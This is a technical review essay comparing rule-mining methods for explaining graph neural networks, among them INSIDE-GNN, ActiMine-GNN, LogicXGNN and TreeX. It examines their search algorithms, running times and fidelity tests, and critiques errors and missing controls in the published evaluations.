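A support threshold can let through a huge number of results, many of them near-duplicates. Data miners call this "pattern explosion". Fischer and Vreeken, in *Sets of Robust Rules, and How to Find Them*, complain that both old and new methods typically yield millions of association rules. Two common remedies, according to *Neurosymbolic Association Rule Mining from Tabular Data* (2025), are to mine rules only for items of interest and to keep only closed sets.

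*Deep Logic Networks* (Tran and d'Avila Garcez, 2018) reads its rules off the weights of a deep belief network, one rule for each hidden unit, and doesn't search for units that are active together. Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, cite this paper but describe the work as mining all sufficiently strong association rules. Like Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues, who also cite it, they object that the work suffers from the explosion described above.

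A deep belief network is a stack of two-layer networks, each connecting visible units to hidden units. For each hidden unit, the algorithm starts with a rule that contains every visible unit, negated if its weight is negative. It gives the rule a "confidence value" equal to the average absolute weight of the units in it (this is not the confidence used for association rules). It then drops any visible unit whose absolute weight is at most half that value, and repeats both steps until the rule stops changing. For example, if a hidden unit has weights of 3, −2 and 0.4, the confidence value starts at 1.8. The third visible unit drops out because 0.4 is less than 0.9, and the value rises to 2.5. The finished rule links the hidden unit to the first visible unit being on and the second being off.

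The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of connections, and the number of rules cannot grow combinatorially. For a digit recogniser with hidden layers of 500 and 1,000 units and ten output classes, the algorithm yields about 11,500 rules, 10,000 of which link one hidden unit to one class. That is far too many to read, but the number is due to the size of the network, not to a search through combinations. The rules also lose accuracy. Tran and d'Avila Garcez report an average loss of about 15% in test accuracy on handwritten digits, relative to the networks.

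Pattern explosion is a real danger for activation rules. Fischer and colleagues use activations from real data to look for rules that link neurons in one layer to neurons in another, and two layers of 20 neurons would allow about a trillion such rules. Instead of searching exhaustively, they start with rules that have a single neuron on the right-hand side and merge them for as long as this improves the rule set. Rules derived from the weights couldn't replace activation rules, because they show which inputs would switch a unit on, not which units are active together when the network processes real data.

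### INSIDE-GNN's exact search

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues chose branch and bound, an exhaustive search with shortcuts. At each step, the algorithm has a current set A and a list of undecided components. It takes the first undecided component and tries two branches, adding the component to A in one and leaving it out for good in the other. Once it has decided on all 20 components, it scores A. Without shortcuts, the search would reach each of the million sets exactly once.

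One shortcut is to skip sets that are not closed. Suppose the search has excluded a component that it could have added to A without losing any matching graph of class c. The longer set may match fewer graphs of the other class and usually carries more surprise. The search reaches that set through another branch, so it abandons the current branch.

The other shortcut is an upper bound, a number that no set further down the branch can exceed. If the bound is below the best score found so far, the search abandons the branch. The score is the number of bits per unit of description length in class c, minus the same ratio in the other class, with a weight on each. Writing U for the undecided components, the bound is

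$$\omega_c\,\frac{\text{bits of }A\cup U\text{ in the class-}c\text{ graphs that match }A}{0.6\,|A|+1}\;-\;\omega_{1-c}\,\frac{\text{bits of }A\text{ in the other graphs that match }A\cup U}{0.6\,|A\cup U|+1}$$

The branch can lead to any set that contains A and some, all or none of the components in U. The bound gives each of the four quantities the value that would be best for the score:

- **Bits in class c, as high as possible.** A longer set has more surprise at any node that still matches it, but it may match fewer graphs. The bound assumes that the set gains the surprise of every undecided component without losing a single graph.
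- **Description length in class c, as short as possible.** Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so the bound uses the length of A, as if the search added nothing.
- **Bits in the other class, as low as possible.** The only graphs certain to match every set on the branch are those with a node at which all the components of A and U are active. The bound counts only these graphs, and only the surprise of A in them.
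- **Description length in the other class, as long as possible.** The score subtracts this ratio, so a larger divisor helps. The bound uses the length of A and U together, as if the search added everything.

No real set could have all four values, since it would have to be short and long at the same time. The bound is therefore loose, as the toy example from earlier sections shows. Suppose the search has found {1, 6} → class 1, with a score of 2.86 (using column totals as background). It has since left out components 1, 3 and 4, added 2, and not yet decided on 5 and 6. Only G1 in class 1 matches {2}. The set {2, 5, 6} would carry 2.98 bits there, and the length of {2} is 1.6, so the first ratio is 1.87. Only G3 in class 0 has components 2, 5 and 6 active at one node. It contributes 1.22 bits over a length of 2.8, so the second ratio is 0.44. The bound is the difference, 1.43, which is below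 2.86, so the search can skip all four sets on this branch. Their actual scores are all negative.

The printed formula has a bitwise "and" of A and U where the version above has their union. This must be a mistake, because the search removes a component from U, the undecided list, when it adds that component to A. The two therefore never overlap, and their "and" is always empty. The first ratio would then be zero, the bound could never be positive, and the search would stop as soon as it found one rule with a positive score. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' own text describes the graphs for the second ratio as those with a node that activates all the components of both A and U, which is the union. Kamal and colleagues repeat the "and" in their follow-up paper.

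### How exact it is

The search is meant to always find the best rule, but the algorithm as printed doesn't quite guarantee this, even with the union.

Skipping sets that are not closed can discard a better, shorter rule, because the score penalizes length. In the toy example, {1, 3} matches three nodes, all in G2, and component 5 is active at all of them, so the search skips {1, 3} in favour of a longer set. But {1, 3} → class 1 scores 1.43 and {1, 3, 5} → class 1 scores only 1.37, because component 5 is so common that its surprise doesn't offset the length penalty. The loss is usually modest. Adding a component with no surprise to a rule of six components lowers the score by about 12% if the matches stay the same.

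A more serious problem is that the printed closure test compares graphs, while a rule matches at nodes. Component 1 is active somewhere in both toy graphs of class 1. If the search leaves it out at the first step, A is still empty, and adding component 1 would lose no graph. The test therefore fails, and the search abandons every set without component 1. One of these is {3, 4, 5}, which matches both graphs of class 1. Adding component 1 to this set would lose G1, so the search should not skip it on these grounds. Comparing the matching nodes would avoid this error, and the software may well do so despite the printed description.

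The bound has a similar flaw. For each graph of the other class that it counts, it uses the surprise of A at the node where A is most surprising. A longer set may match that graph only at a different node, where A is less surprising. The bound can then subtract too much, and the search can cut off the branch that contains the best rule. The bound would be safe if it used only nodes where all the components of A and U are active.

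### The outer loop and its running time

When a search ends, INSIDE-GNN adds the winning rule to its list and updates the background model. It then starts a new search instead of taking the runner-up, because the update changes the other rules' scores. Some scores can rise, because they subtract the surprise of matches in the other class, and the update reduces that surprise too. The loop stops after ten rules for a given layer and class, or once the best score falls below 10.

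With three layers and two classes, the limit is 60 rules. INSIDE-GNN reached it on three of the six datasets and found as few as 20 rules on BA2. Because it mines each layer separately, rules from different layers can repeat each other. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest that a later version could treat the rules from earlier layers as prior knowledge.

The search took 3 minutes on BA2 and 59 hours on DD. The table lists these times next to those that Kamal and colleagues later reported for an exact search and for Monte Carlo tree search, a heuristic.

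| Dataset | Nodes in total | Rules found by INSIDE-GNN | INSIDE-GNN, exact search | Kamal and colleagues, exact search | Kamal and colleagues, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 25,000 | 20 | 0:03 | 2:22 | 0:37 |
| AIDS | 31,400 | 60 | 1:26 | 11:14 | 14:24 |
| BBBP | 39,500 | 60 | 1:40 | 13:29 | 5:15 |
| Proteins | 43,400 | 29 | 2:17 | – | – |
| Mutagen | 131,500 | 60 | 11:39 | 69:16 | 35:10 |
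| DD | 313,000 | 47 | 59:00 | – | – |

The number of nodes explains only part of the difference in running time. AIDS has about a quarter more nodes than BA2 but took 29 times as long, or nearly ten times as long per rule. It is unclear how much the shortcuts helped, because Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues don't report how many sets the search scored. The DD run was long enough to score all million sets for each of the 47 rules without shortcuts, at 4.3 milliseconds per set, which would be a plausible speed for Python code.

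They point out that an analyst has to run the search only once per model, but concede that the times show "only the feasibility of the proposed method, not its practical application". The networks in these experiments are also very narrow. With 30 components per layer, there would be 1,024 times as many sets, and if the running time grew at the same rate, DD would take almost seven years.

### Beam search and tree search

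Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggested beam search and Monte Carlo tree search as alternatives, and Kamal and colleagues tried both. Both methods keep the same outer loop, but neither guarantees that the next rule is the best one.

Beam search builds rules one component at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates at each length. Kamal and colleagues keep the best 20, stop at nine components, and return the rule with the highest score at any length. For a layer with 20 components, this requires scoring at most about 2,500 sets instead of about a million. Every beam search run took less than twenty minutes, while their exact search took 69 hours on the Mutagen dataset.

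Beam search can miss a good combination if its parts score poorly on their own. In the toy example, components 3 and 4 each occur in all four graphs, so each scores zero alone, but {3, 4} → class 1 scores 1.43. A beam of 20 can keep every individual component but only 20 of the 190 pairs. The length limit also excludes some good rules, including one of the two most discriminating rules that INSIDE-GNN found on BA2, the rule for class 0, which has ten components.

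Monte Carlo tree search uses random trials to decide which branches to explore. Each trial moves down the tree of partial rules, favouring branches that have led to high scores and branches it has rarely visited. It then fills in the undecided components at random, scores the resulting rule, and credits that score to every branch along the path. Kamal and colleagues allow 100,000 trials per rule and use the upper bound to skip branches that cannot lead to a high enough score. A search also ends if it has visited one branch more than 500 times.

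On three datasets, tree search took roughly a quarter to a half as long as the exact search. On AIDS it took longer, even though the run was cut short. These limited savings are not surprising, since 100,000 trials is about a tenth of the number of sets.

The exact-search times used in these comparisons are between six and 47 times as long as those in the INSIDE-GNN paper. The difference is hard to explain, because both papers report the same processor model, dataset sizes and limits on the rules. Kamal and colleagues don't comment on it. If exact search took only as long as the INSIDE-GNN paper reports, tree search was slower than exact search on all four datasets, while beam search was still much faster on the three molecular ones.

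The researchers measured the loss of quality by adding up the scores of all the rules each method found. On the three molecular datasets, exact search had the highest total, followed by tree search and then beam search. Beam search also found rules on the AIDS dataset that the researchers say cover too many nodes.

On BA2, tree search had a higher total score than exact search. For class 0 in the last layer, the first two rules from exact search scored 700 and 261, while those from tree search scored 674 and 433. Tree search chose a slightly worse first rule, which left more for the second rule to explain. Because the rules are chosen one at a time, finding the best rule at each step doesn't guarantee the best list.

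Kamal and colleagues also let both heuristics use rules that require some components to be inactive. A rule can then require each of the 20 components to be active, require it to be inactive, or ignore it, which gives 3<sup>20</sup> rules, about 3.5 billion. These include all the old rules, so a perfect search would do at least as well as before. But the results improved only on BA2 and AIDS, and tree search was too slow to produce any results for Mutagen.

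### Mining frequent patterns in ActiMine-GNN

Raj and Mileo's ActiMine-GNN avoids the difficult search by first collecting every set that reaches a minimum share of nodes, whatever the class. This is easier because if a set is too rare, all its extensions are too, so the search can skip them without calculating a bound.

This step uses FP-growth, a standard algorithm that stores the activation matrix in a compact tree. The algorithm sorts each node's active components from most to least common, and sorted lists that begin the same way share a path in the tree. In the toy matrix, component 5 is the most common and component 3 is second. All ten nodes with component 3 active also have component 5 active, so their lists all begin with 5, 3.

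The algorithm then takes each component in turn and looks at the components that come before it in the lists. Suppose a set must match at least three nodes to count as frequent. Component 1 appears in five lists. In two of them it follows 6 and 2, in another two it follows 5 and 3, and in one it follows 5, 3 and 6. Component 2 occurs in only two of these lists, so no frequent set can contain both 1 and 2. Counting the rest gives five frequent sets: {1}, {1, 3}, {1, 5}, {1, 6} and {1, 3, 5}. The algorithm finds them without testing all 32 sets that contain component 1.

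Discarding sets that are not closed leaves {1}, {1, 6} and {1, 3, 5}. In ActiMine-GNN, unlike in INSIDE-GNN, this step doesn't affect the best available score. The sets {1, 3} and {1, 3, 5} match the same nodes, so they have the same confidence and lift, and neither measure penalizes length. A small decision tree then turns the top-ranked closed sets (at most 100 per layer) into final rules. Raj and Mileo report 8 to 15 final rules per layer.

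FP-growth is guaranteed to find every set above the minimum support. ActiMine-GNN gives up any guarantee of finding rarer sets, however closely they follow the network's decision.

ActiMine-GNN should be faster than INSIDE-GNN, because it mines each layer once instead of running up to 20 searches on it. But FP-growth can still produce a very large number of patterns if many components are active at the same nodes. If enough nodes to pass the threshold share 15 active components, it produces 32,767 frequent sets before the closure step reduces them. Raj and Mileo say that FP-growth copes well with sparse activations and was consistently faster than Eclat, another mining algorithm, in their tests. In their abstract, they promise results on scaling and the amount of computation needed, but they report no running times, and their networks have 20 components per layer, the same as INSIDE-GNN's.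 The claim that ActiMine-GNN scales better is therefore plausible but untested.

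## Whether a rule set reproduces the network's decisions

INSIDE-GNN returns between 20 and 60 rules for a whole network. If these rules summarize the network, knowing how a graph matches them should be enough to predict which class the network gives it. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues test this with a surrogate, a simple model trained to give the same outputs as the network.

### The surrogate test

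Each graph becomes a row of numbers, one for each rule, giving how many of the graph's nodes match that rule. In the toy example, the number for {1, 6} is 2 for G1, 1 for G2, and 0 for G3 and G4. A decision tree is then trained on these rows to predict the network's output, including its mistakes. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether at least three nodes match a certain rule, and the answers lead to a class. For the toy graphs, a single question about {1, 6} would be enough. The tree's score is the share of test graphs on which it agrees with the network.

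Agreement with the network ranges from 86% on DD to 98% on BA2. But a model that always gave the network's more common output would also agree with it fairly often, and Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues don't report how often. The class sizes in the datasets give only a rough estimate of that figure, because the network's outputs may be split differently.

Another experiment in the paper measures how often the network's decision changes when part of each graph is deleted, both overall and for each output class. The actual split can be calculated from these results. On BBBP, one way of choosing the deletions changed 29.5% of all decisions, 96.5% of those for class 0 and 13.7% of those for class 1. These figures are consistent only if the network puts about 19% of the molecules in class 0 and 81% in class 1. The same calculation works for the other datasets. The table's last column shows how much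 of the error of a constant guess the tree eliminates, assuming that the test graphs have the same split.

| Dataset | Rules | Agreement with the network | Larger class, by dataset labels | Larger class, by network outputs | Error of a constant guess eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 96% |
| AIDS | 60 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 79% |
| BBBP | 60 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 42% |
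| Mutagen | 60 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 67% |
| DD | 47 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 59% |
| Proteins | 29 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 63% |

BBBP has the third-highest agreement between tree and network, but the weakest result. If the tree was tested on a tenth of the data, as the network was, it matched the network on only about 13 more of the 164 molecules than a constant guess would have. On the other five datasets, the tree eliminates more than half of the constant guess's error.

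### What the agreement can show

The results are good evidence that the rule sets retain much of the information that determines the network's output. The rule sets may retain more than the table shows, because a decision tree is a crude way to combine counts.

But the tree gets its inputs from inside the network. To count the matches in a new molecule, you have to run the network on it and look at the hidden layers. The counts for last-layer rules are a coarse record of the same numbers that the network pools to compute its class scores. The network has therefore done most of the computation before the tree is applied, and many other records of the last layer might also allow a tree to agree closely with the network.

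A related method provides some evidence for this. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, trained decision trees to predict a graph network's output from the average value of each last-layer component. They found that a few components, each with its own cut-off, were often enough to come close to the network's accuracy, with no search for groups of components. Their trees used exact averages, whereas the INSIDE-GNN trees used only counts of matching nodes, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it still raises the question of what the mined groups add.

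A control experiment could test how much the agreement depends on the mining. It would draw random sets of components from the same layers, with the same lengths as the mined rules and about as many matching nodes, and train the same kind of tree on them. If 60 random sets gave 85% agreement on Mutagen, the 87% for the mined rules would be little evidence that the mining helps. A simpler control would count the nodes at which each single component is active. Three layers of 20 components give 60 counts, as many as there are rules for AIDS, BBBP and Mutagen. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report neither control.

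Even if the mined rules did much better than random sets, that would only show a correlation with the decision. Suppose a network classifies a molecule as mutagenic because of a nitro group, and the components in one rule are active at the carbon ring that nitro groups usually attach to. Counting that rule's matches would predict the network's output well, even if those components had no influence on it.

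Two details of the test also make the results harder to interpret. First, the test graphs were new to the tree, but apparently not to the rule search. The best BA2 rule matches 474 graphs in class 1, but the training data would contain only about 395 graphs of that class, so the search must have used other graphs as well. It may have chosen some rules because they happened to separate the test graphs, though with so few rules the effect is probably small. Second, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues don't report the size of their trees, so readers can't tell whether the trees are simple enough to be a summary that people could follow.

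On BA2, a surrogate that used only the best rule, predicting class 1 whenever a graph matched it, would agree with the network on about 96% of the graphs. The other 19 rules raise agreement by only about two percentage points, so BA2 is a weak test of whether a set of rules can summarize a network.

### What the rule sets contain

Rules from the first layer tend to match more nodes per graph, which Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues attribute to common features of a node's immediate surroundings. Scores rise with each layer. On BA2, AIDS, DD and Proteins, a few rules, all from the last layer, match most of one class and little of the other. This is to be expected, since only the last layer feeds directly into the decision, and training pushes it to separate the classes.

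The rules that match both classes at similar rates help to cover all the graphs but do little to explain the decision. For the more complex datasets, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues concede that no single rule fully separates the classes and suggest combining several.

They also found that even a rule that occurs in almost every graph of both classes can distinguish the classes well if the tree uses the number of matching nodes. For example, a pattern that marks carbon atoms in rings would occur in most drug-like molecules, but a molecule with 14 matches probably has several rings, while a molecule with six probably has one.

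The surrogate test therefore evaluates the rules together with information that is in neither their definition nor their score. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest adding counts to the rules in future work. Raw counts also grow with the size of the graph. If a first-layer rule matches nearly every atom, its count is close to the number of atoms in the molecule, and the tree could use it to separate large molecules from small ones. Agreement gained this way would have little to do with the components in the rule.

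### ActiMine-GNN's decision tree

ActiMine-GNN takes its final rules from a decision tree, which INSIDE-GNN uses only as a test. Raj and Mileo describe each graph by the share of its nodes that match each of the top-ranked patterns, at most 100 per layer. They then train the tree on these shares, with at most four questions on any path and at least three graphs at the end of each. Every path from the first question to a class becomes one activation rule.

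A tree four yes-or-no questions deep has at most 16 endpoints, which explains why the method finds between 8 and 15 rules per layer. The tree contains at most 15 questions, so most of the 100 patterns don't appear in it. The number of rules follows no consistent trend across layers. From the first layer to the third, it falls from 14 to 12 to 8 on BA2, rises from 9 to 13 to 15 on BBBP, and goes from 8 to 10 to 9 on AIDS.

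One of the second-layer rules for BA2 assigns a graph to class 0 (the ring of five nodes) if at least one node matches pattern 13 and at least one node, possibly a different one, matches pattern 27. An ActiMine-GNN rule can thus combine several groups of components at several places in a graph, while an INSIDE-GNN rule consists of one group at one node.

The paper is inconsistent about what the tree's questions measure. Its definition of the tree uses the share of matching nodes, but its examples use counts, with cut-offs typically between 1 and 3. The two can give different answers, because one match is 10% of the atoms in a ten-atom molecule but 2% in a fifty-atom one.

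Raj and Mileo report that the 12 second-layer rules for BA2 cover more than 95% of the test graphs. Every graph follows some path to the end of the decision tree, but they count a graph as covered only if its rule marks at least one node. A path on which every answer is "fewer than" could mark none, which may account for the remaining graphs.

It is doubtful whether these trees are surrogates for the network. The printed definition uses the dataset's labels, as the definitions of confidence and lift do, although the paper has a separate symbol for the network's predicted class. Read literally, this means the tree is trained to predict the labels from the network's activations, rather than to predict the network's decisions. On BBBP, a tree that predicted every test label correctly would disagree with the network on 21% of the test molecules.

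The results don't show how well the surrogate tree reproduces the network's decisions. Raj and Mileo first define "fidelity" as agreement between the tree and the network, but later in the same section they define it as the share of graphs that keep their class when only the part marked by a rule remains. The reported scores of 0.94 for BA2, 0.91 for AIDS and 0.88 for BBBP use the second definition, so they measure how well the marked parts of graphs work as explanations.

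Raj and Mileo describe a proper surrogate test in their conclusion. They counted the nodes supporting each rule and trained XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on those counts. They say its predictions aligned closely with the network's outputs, but they give no figures and leave measuring this agreement to future work. Of the two methods, only INSIDE-GNN has published figures on this question.

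### Other summaries of whole networks

Raj and Mileo studied hidden layers in 2024 with Functional Semantic Activation Mapping (FSAM), which links hidden units whose activations are correlated and tracks how class-specific activity appears and fades from layer to layer. FSAM produces no rules, so it can't be tested for agreement with the network. Raj and Mileo report that units lose their class-specific activations as networks get deeper. This seems to contradict the INSIDE-GNN results, in which later layers separate the classes better. Both may be true, since repeated averaging over neighbours eventually makes the nodes' vectors hard to tell apart, and the INSIDE-GNN networks, with only three layers, may be too shallow for this to happen.

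LogicXGNN is closer to activation rules. The small tree described above selects a few last-layer components and a cut-off for each. Geng and colleagues then apply the cut-offs to every node to get a pattern of zeros and ones, and combine each node's pattern with a code for the shape of its surroundings. Each combination of pattern and shape is a predicate, and a graph has the predicate if at least one of its nodes does. A second decision tree predicts the network's output from the predicates. Unlike an activation rule, a predicate requires certain components to be inactive as well as others to be active.

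Small decision trees then learn which node labels go with each predicate, so anyone can check a rule on a new molecule without running the network. This test is harder than the one for INSIDE-GNN, because the rules have to work from the graph itself and not from the network's activations. In a toy example with five graphs, the final rule is that a graph belongs to class 1 exactly when one of its nodes has two edges.

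Geng and colleagues measure agreement on the 20% of graphs held out for testing, weighted so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. Always guessing the same class therefore scores 50%. A graph that satisfies no rule, or satisfies rules for both classes, counts as a failure. On Mutagenicity (the Mutagen dataset), the weighted agreement between the rules and the network is 81.4%, which eliminates 63% of the error of a constant guess. INSIDE-GNN eliminates a similar share, 67%, although the networks and the weighting differ. The method took about ten minutes, compared with almost 12 hours for INSIDE-GNN's exact search. The scores are the best over several tree depths, so they may be slightly too high.

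*GraphTrail* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024) starts from pieces of graphs instead of components. It selects the pieces that matter most to the network by their Shapley values, a measure from game theory of how much each contributor adds on average. It then searches for a logical formula over these pieces that gives the same outputs as the network. Geng and colleagues tested it twice, once with its internal representation of the pieces and once with the subgraphs it shows to the user. The table gives these results together with those of LogicXGNN and the newer method TreeX.

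| Dataset | GraphTrail, internal pieces | GraphTrail, subgraphs shown | LogicXGNN | TreeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes (artificial) | 84.7% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 89.0% |
| BBBP | 97.2% | 50.0% | 85.3% | – |
| Mutagenicity | 73.9% | 65.9% | 81.4% | 80.4% |
| NCI1 (anticancer activity) | 68.7% | 60.0% | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| IMDB (film casts) | 66.7% | 35.4% | 74.2% | – |

On BBBP, GraphTrail's agreement drops from 97% to 50%, the level of a constant guess. None of the subgraphs it showed were chemically valid, so no molecule matched them and every molecule was put in the same class. Geng and colleagues traced this to a function that attaches node labels to the wrong nodes, and they report that GraphTrail's developers acknowledged the bug. The drop is therefore not evidence that GraphTrail's internal formula is wrong, but it does show that a method can have high internal agreement even when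 the explanation people read fails to reproduce the network's decisions. The INSIDE-GNN test is also internal because its tree uses groups of components, and Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that the tree is not yet interpretable for this reason. They don't repeat the test after translating the rules into subgraphs.

LogicXGNN also has weaknesses that its averages don't show. On BBBP, its rules cover 98% of the molecules that pass the blood–brain barrier but only 48% of those that don't. These figures average 73%, well below the reported agreement of 85.3%, perhaps because coverage is measured against the dataset's labels and so includes the network's own mistakes. On a large dataset of Twitch users, agreement is only about 60%.

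A perfect score can also mean very little. Two of the networks that Geng and colleagues trained on BAMultiShapes were right only 47.5% of the time, and LogicXGNN agreed with both on every graph, probably because these networks put every graph in the same class, which a single trivial rule can reproduce. A rule set can also be correct for the data without describing the network. In this dataset, a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains two of three shapes (a house, a wheel and a grid), and Geng and colleagues say that LogicXGNN recovers this rule completely at a tree depth of ten. But their main network for the dataset is right only 80.5% of the time, so a rule set that stated only the true rule would disagree with it on about a fifth of the graphs.

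TreeX is designed to reproduce the network's scores for each class as well as its final choice. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, group similar node vectors into "concepts" and learn rules about which concepts are present or absent. Each rule has a vector. For a given graph, TreeX computes a weighted sum of the active rules' vectors and feeds it into the network's original final layers. It learns the weights by matching its output to the network's scores.

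TreeX's agreement figures are similar to LogicXGNN's on Mutagenicity and NCI1, and higher on BAMultiShapes. Lu and colleagues copied the LogicXGNN results from the earlier paper, and their own formula doesn't weight the classes, so small differences mean little. On Mutagenicity, the TreeX result also varies by about eight percentage points between runs.

Measuring how closely the class probabilities match is a stricter test than measuring agreement on the final choice. The score is 100% if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 0% if they don't overlap. TreeX scores 97% on BA2, 79% on Mutagenicity and 76% on NCI1.

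Lu and colleagues also tested TreeX without the rules, letting it weight the individual concepts directly. The match in probabilities fell from 97% to 64% on BA2 and from 79% to 68% on Mutagenicity, and it fell on the three other datasets as well. This suggests that combinations carry information that TreeX can't recover from single concepts. The experiment comes close to the missing control, but it compares learned rules with no rules, so it doesn't show how well random combinations would do.

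Another experiment deleted single rules from TreeX's reconstruction and left the original network unchanged. Removing the most important rules lowered the score of the predicted class. This shows which rules the reconstruction depends on, but the network may reach the same scores in another way.

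## Removing or keeping the parts of the input that a rule points to

A surrogate can agree with the network by relying on features that only correlate with a decision. Changing the input is a more direct test. If a rule points to the atoms behind a decision, removing those atoms should change the decision, and keeping only those atoms should preserve it. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues ran both tests on INSIDE-GNN's rules and on four established methods for explaining single decisions.

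### From a rule to a mask

A rule describes a whole dataset, but these tests need a mask for one particular graph. The starting point is the set of nodes that match the rule, such as nodes 1 and 3 of G1 for the toy rule {1, 6} → class 1. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues turn such nodes into a mask in four ways:

- The node mask contains the matching nodes and the edges attached to them.
- The ego mask contains the whole ego-graph of each matching node, with a radius equal to the rule's layer.
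- The decay mask gives every edge a weight, which is larger near the matching nodes.
- The top-k mask contains only the *k* edges with the largest of these weights, where *k* is 5 or 10.

The ego mask includes everything that could have activated the rule's components, along with much that probably didn't. The node mask is usually smaller but may miss the cause, which can lie up to three edges away for a layer-3 rule. The decay mask is a compromise. If *M* is the set of matching nodes and ℓ the rule's layer, node *v* gets the weight

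$$w_v=\sum_{\substack{a\in M\\ \mathrm{dist}(v,a)\le \ell}}\frac{1}{2^{\,1+\mathrm{dist}(v,a)}}$$

and the weight of an edge is the sum of the weights of its two ends. In the chain a–b–c, suppose that only a matches a rule from layer 2. The three nodes then have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the edge a–b has a weight of 0.75 and b–c has a weight of 0.375.

Most graphs match several rules, and each rule gives a different mask. For each type of mask, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use the rule whose mask scores best in the deletion test.

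### The two tests and their names

Let $m_i$ be the mask for graph $G_i$, and $G_i\setminus m_i$ the rest of the graph. The deletion test measures how often the decision changes when the mask is gone, and the retention test how often it changes when only the mask is left:

$$\text{deletion score}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{GNN}(G_i\setminus m_i)\neq \mathrm{GNN}(G_i)\big],\qquad \text{retention loss}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{GNN}(m_i)\neq \mathrm{GNN}(G_i)\big]$$

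The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A good explanation has a high deletion score and a low retention loss. Both measures also have a version that averages the drop in the probability of the original class instead of counting changed decisions.

A mask that covers the whole graph has a retention loss of zero, and removing it will often change the decision too. The scores therefore mean little without the size of the mask, which Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report as sparsity:

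$$\text{sparsity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1-\frac{|m_i|}{|G_i|}\Big)$$

A sparsity of 0.9 means that the mask covers a tenth of the graph.

Papers name these measures inconsistently, so readers have to check the formulas before comparing numbers across papers. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues call the deletion score "fidelity" and the retention loss "infidelity". Raj and Mileo use "fidelity" for the share of decisions that stay the same in the retention test, and "sparsity" for the share of the graph inside the mask, so lower sparsity is better. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, use "Fid+" for removing the explanation and "Fid−" for keeping it, while the formulas in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reverse the two.

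### INSIDE-GNN in the deletion test

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues used four methods for comparison, which find masks in different ways. GNNExplainer, from 2019, learns a separate mask for each graph. It gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights so that the masked graph keeps its original prediction, with a penalty for large masks. PGExplainer has the same aim but trains a model that produces masks for many graphs. PGM-Explainer fits a probabilistic model to the network's responses to altered graphs and selects only nodes. Grad uses the gradient of the network's output to estimate how much each part of the input matters.

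INSIDE-GNN's best type of mask changed more decisions than any of these methods on all six datasets. On Mutagen, removing the node masks changed 83.3% of decisions, compared with 33.8% for PGM-Explainer and 40.0% for GNNExplainer with its ten strongest edges.

| Dataset | INSIDE-GNN, node mask | Share of graph removed | INSIDE-GNN, top 5 edges | Best competitor with 5 edges | PGM-Explainer | Share of graph removed |
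|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 0.494 | 99.8% | 0.917 | 0.516 (PGExplainer) | 0.000 | – |
| AIDS | 0.076 | 10% | 0.058 | 0.019 (PGExplainer) | 0.028 | 15% |
| BBBP | 0.336 | 13% | 0.260 | 0.125 (PGExplainer) | 0.198 | 12% |
| Mutagen | 0.833 | 27% | 0.629 | 0.305 (GNNExplainer) | 0.338 | 4% |
| DD | 0.567 | 23% | 0.421 | 0.085 (Grad) | 0.339 | 3% |
| Proteins | 0.634 | 57% | 0.086 | 0.081 (Grad) | 0.207 | 5% |

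Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report an average gain over the best competitor of 231% for the fall in probability and 207% for changed decisions. These figures seem to be ratios rather than increases, because dividing INSIDE-GNN's best score on each dataset by the best competing score gives averages of about 2.2 and 2.3. A score 2.3 times as high is an increase of 130%.

A bigger problem is that the mask reported for each graph is the one that does best in the deletion test, out of the masks from all the matching rules. Suppose every mask had a 5% chance of changing the decision for reasons unrelated to its content. With 60 independent tries, at least one mask would succeed 95% of the time. Real masks overlap and few graphs will match all 60 rules, so the true effect must be smaller, but it could still account for much of the lead. GNNExplainer has no such advantage, because it learns a single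 mask and optimizes it for retention, not deletion. A fairer comparison would choose the rule in advance, for example the highest-scoring rule that the graph matches, or give random masks of the same size the same number of tries.

The size of the masks also affects the results. On BA2, the node, ego and decay masks have a sparsity of 0.002 to 0.011, so removing them deletes about 99% or more of the graph. The network puts whatever is left in class 0. This changes the decision for every graph that was in class 1 and for none of the others, which gives the score of 0.494. Grad gets the same score by removing a fifth of the graph.

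The top-5 masks are more informative because every method removes the same number of edges. INSIDE-GNN scores 0.917 on BA2 at a sparsity of 0.905, against 0.516 for PGExplainer. It also scores at least twice as high as the best competitor on AIDS, BBBP, Mutagen and DD. Its large lead almost disappears on Proteins. With ten edges on BA2, PGExplainer is slightly ahead (0.517 against 0.496), although Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues say INSIDE-GNN does better at equal sparsity.

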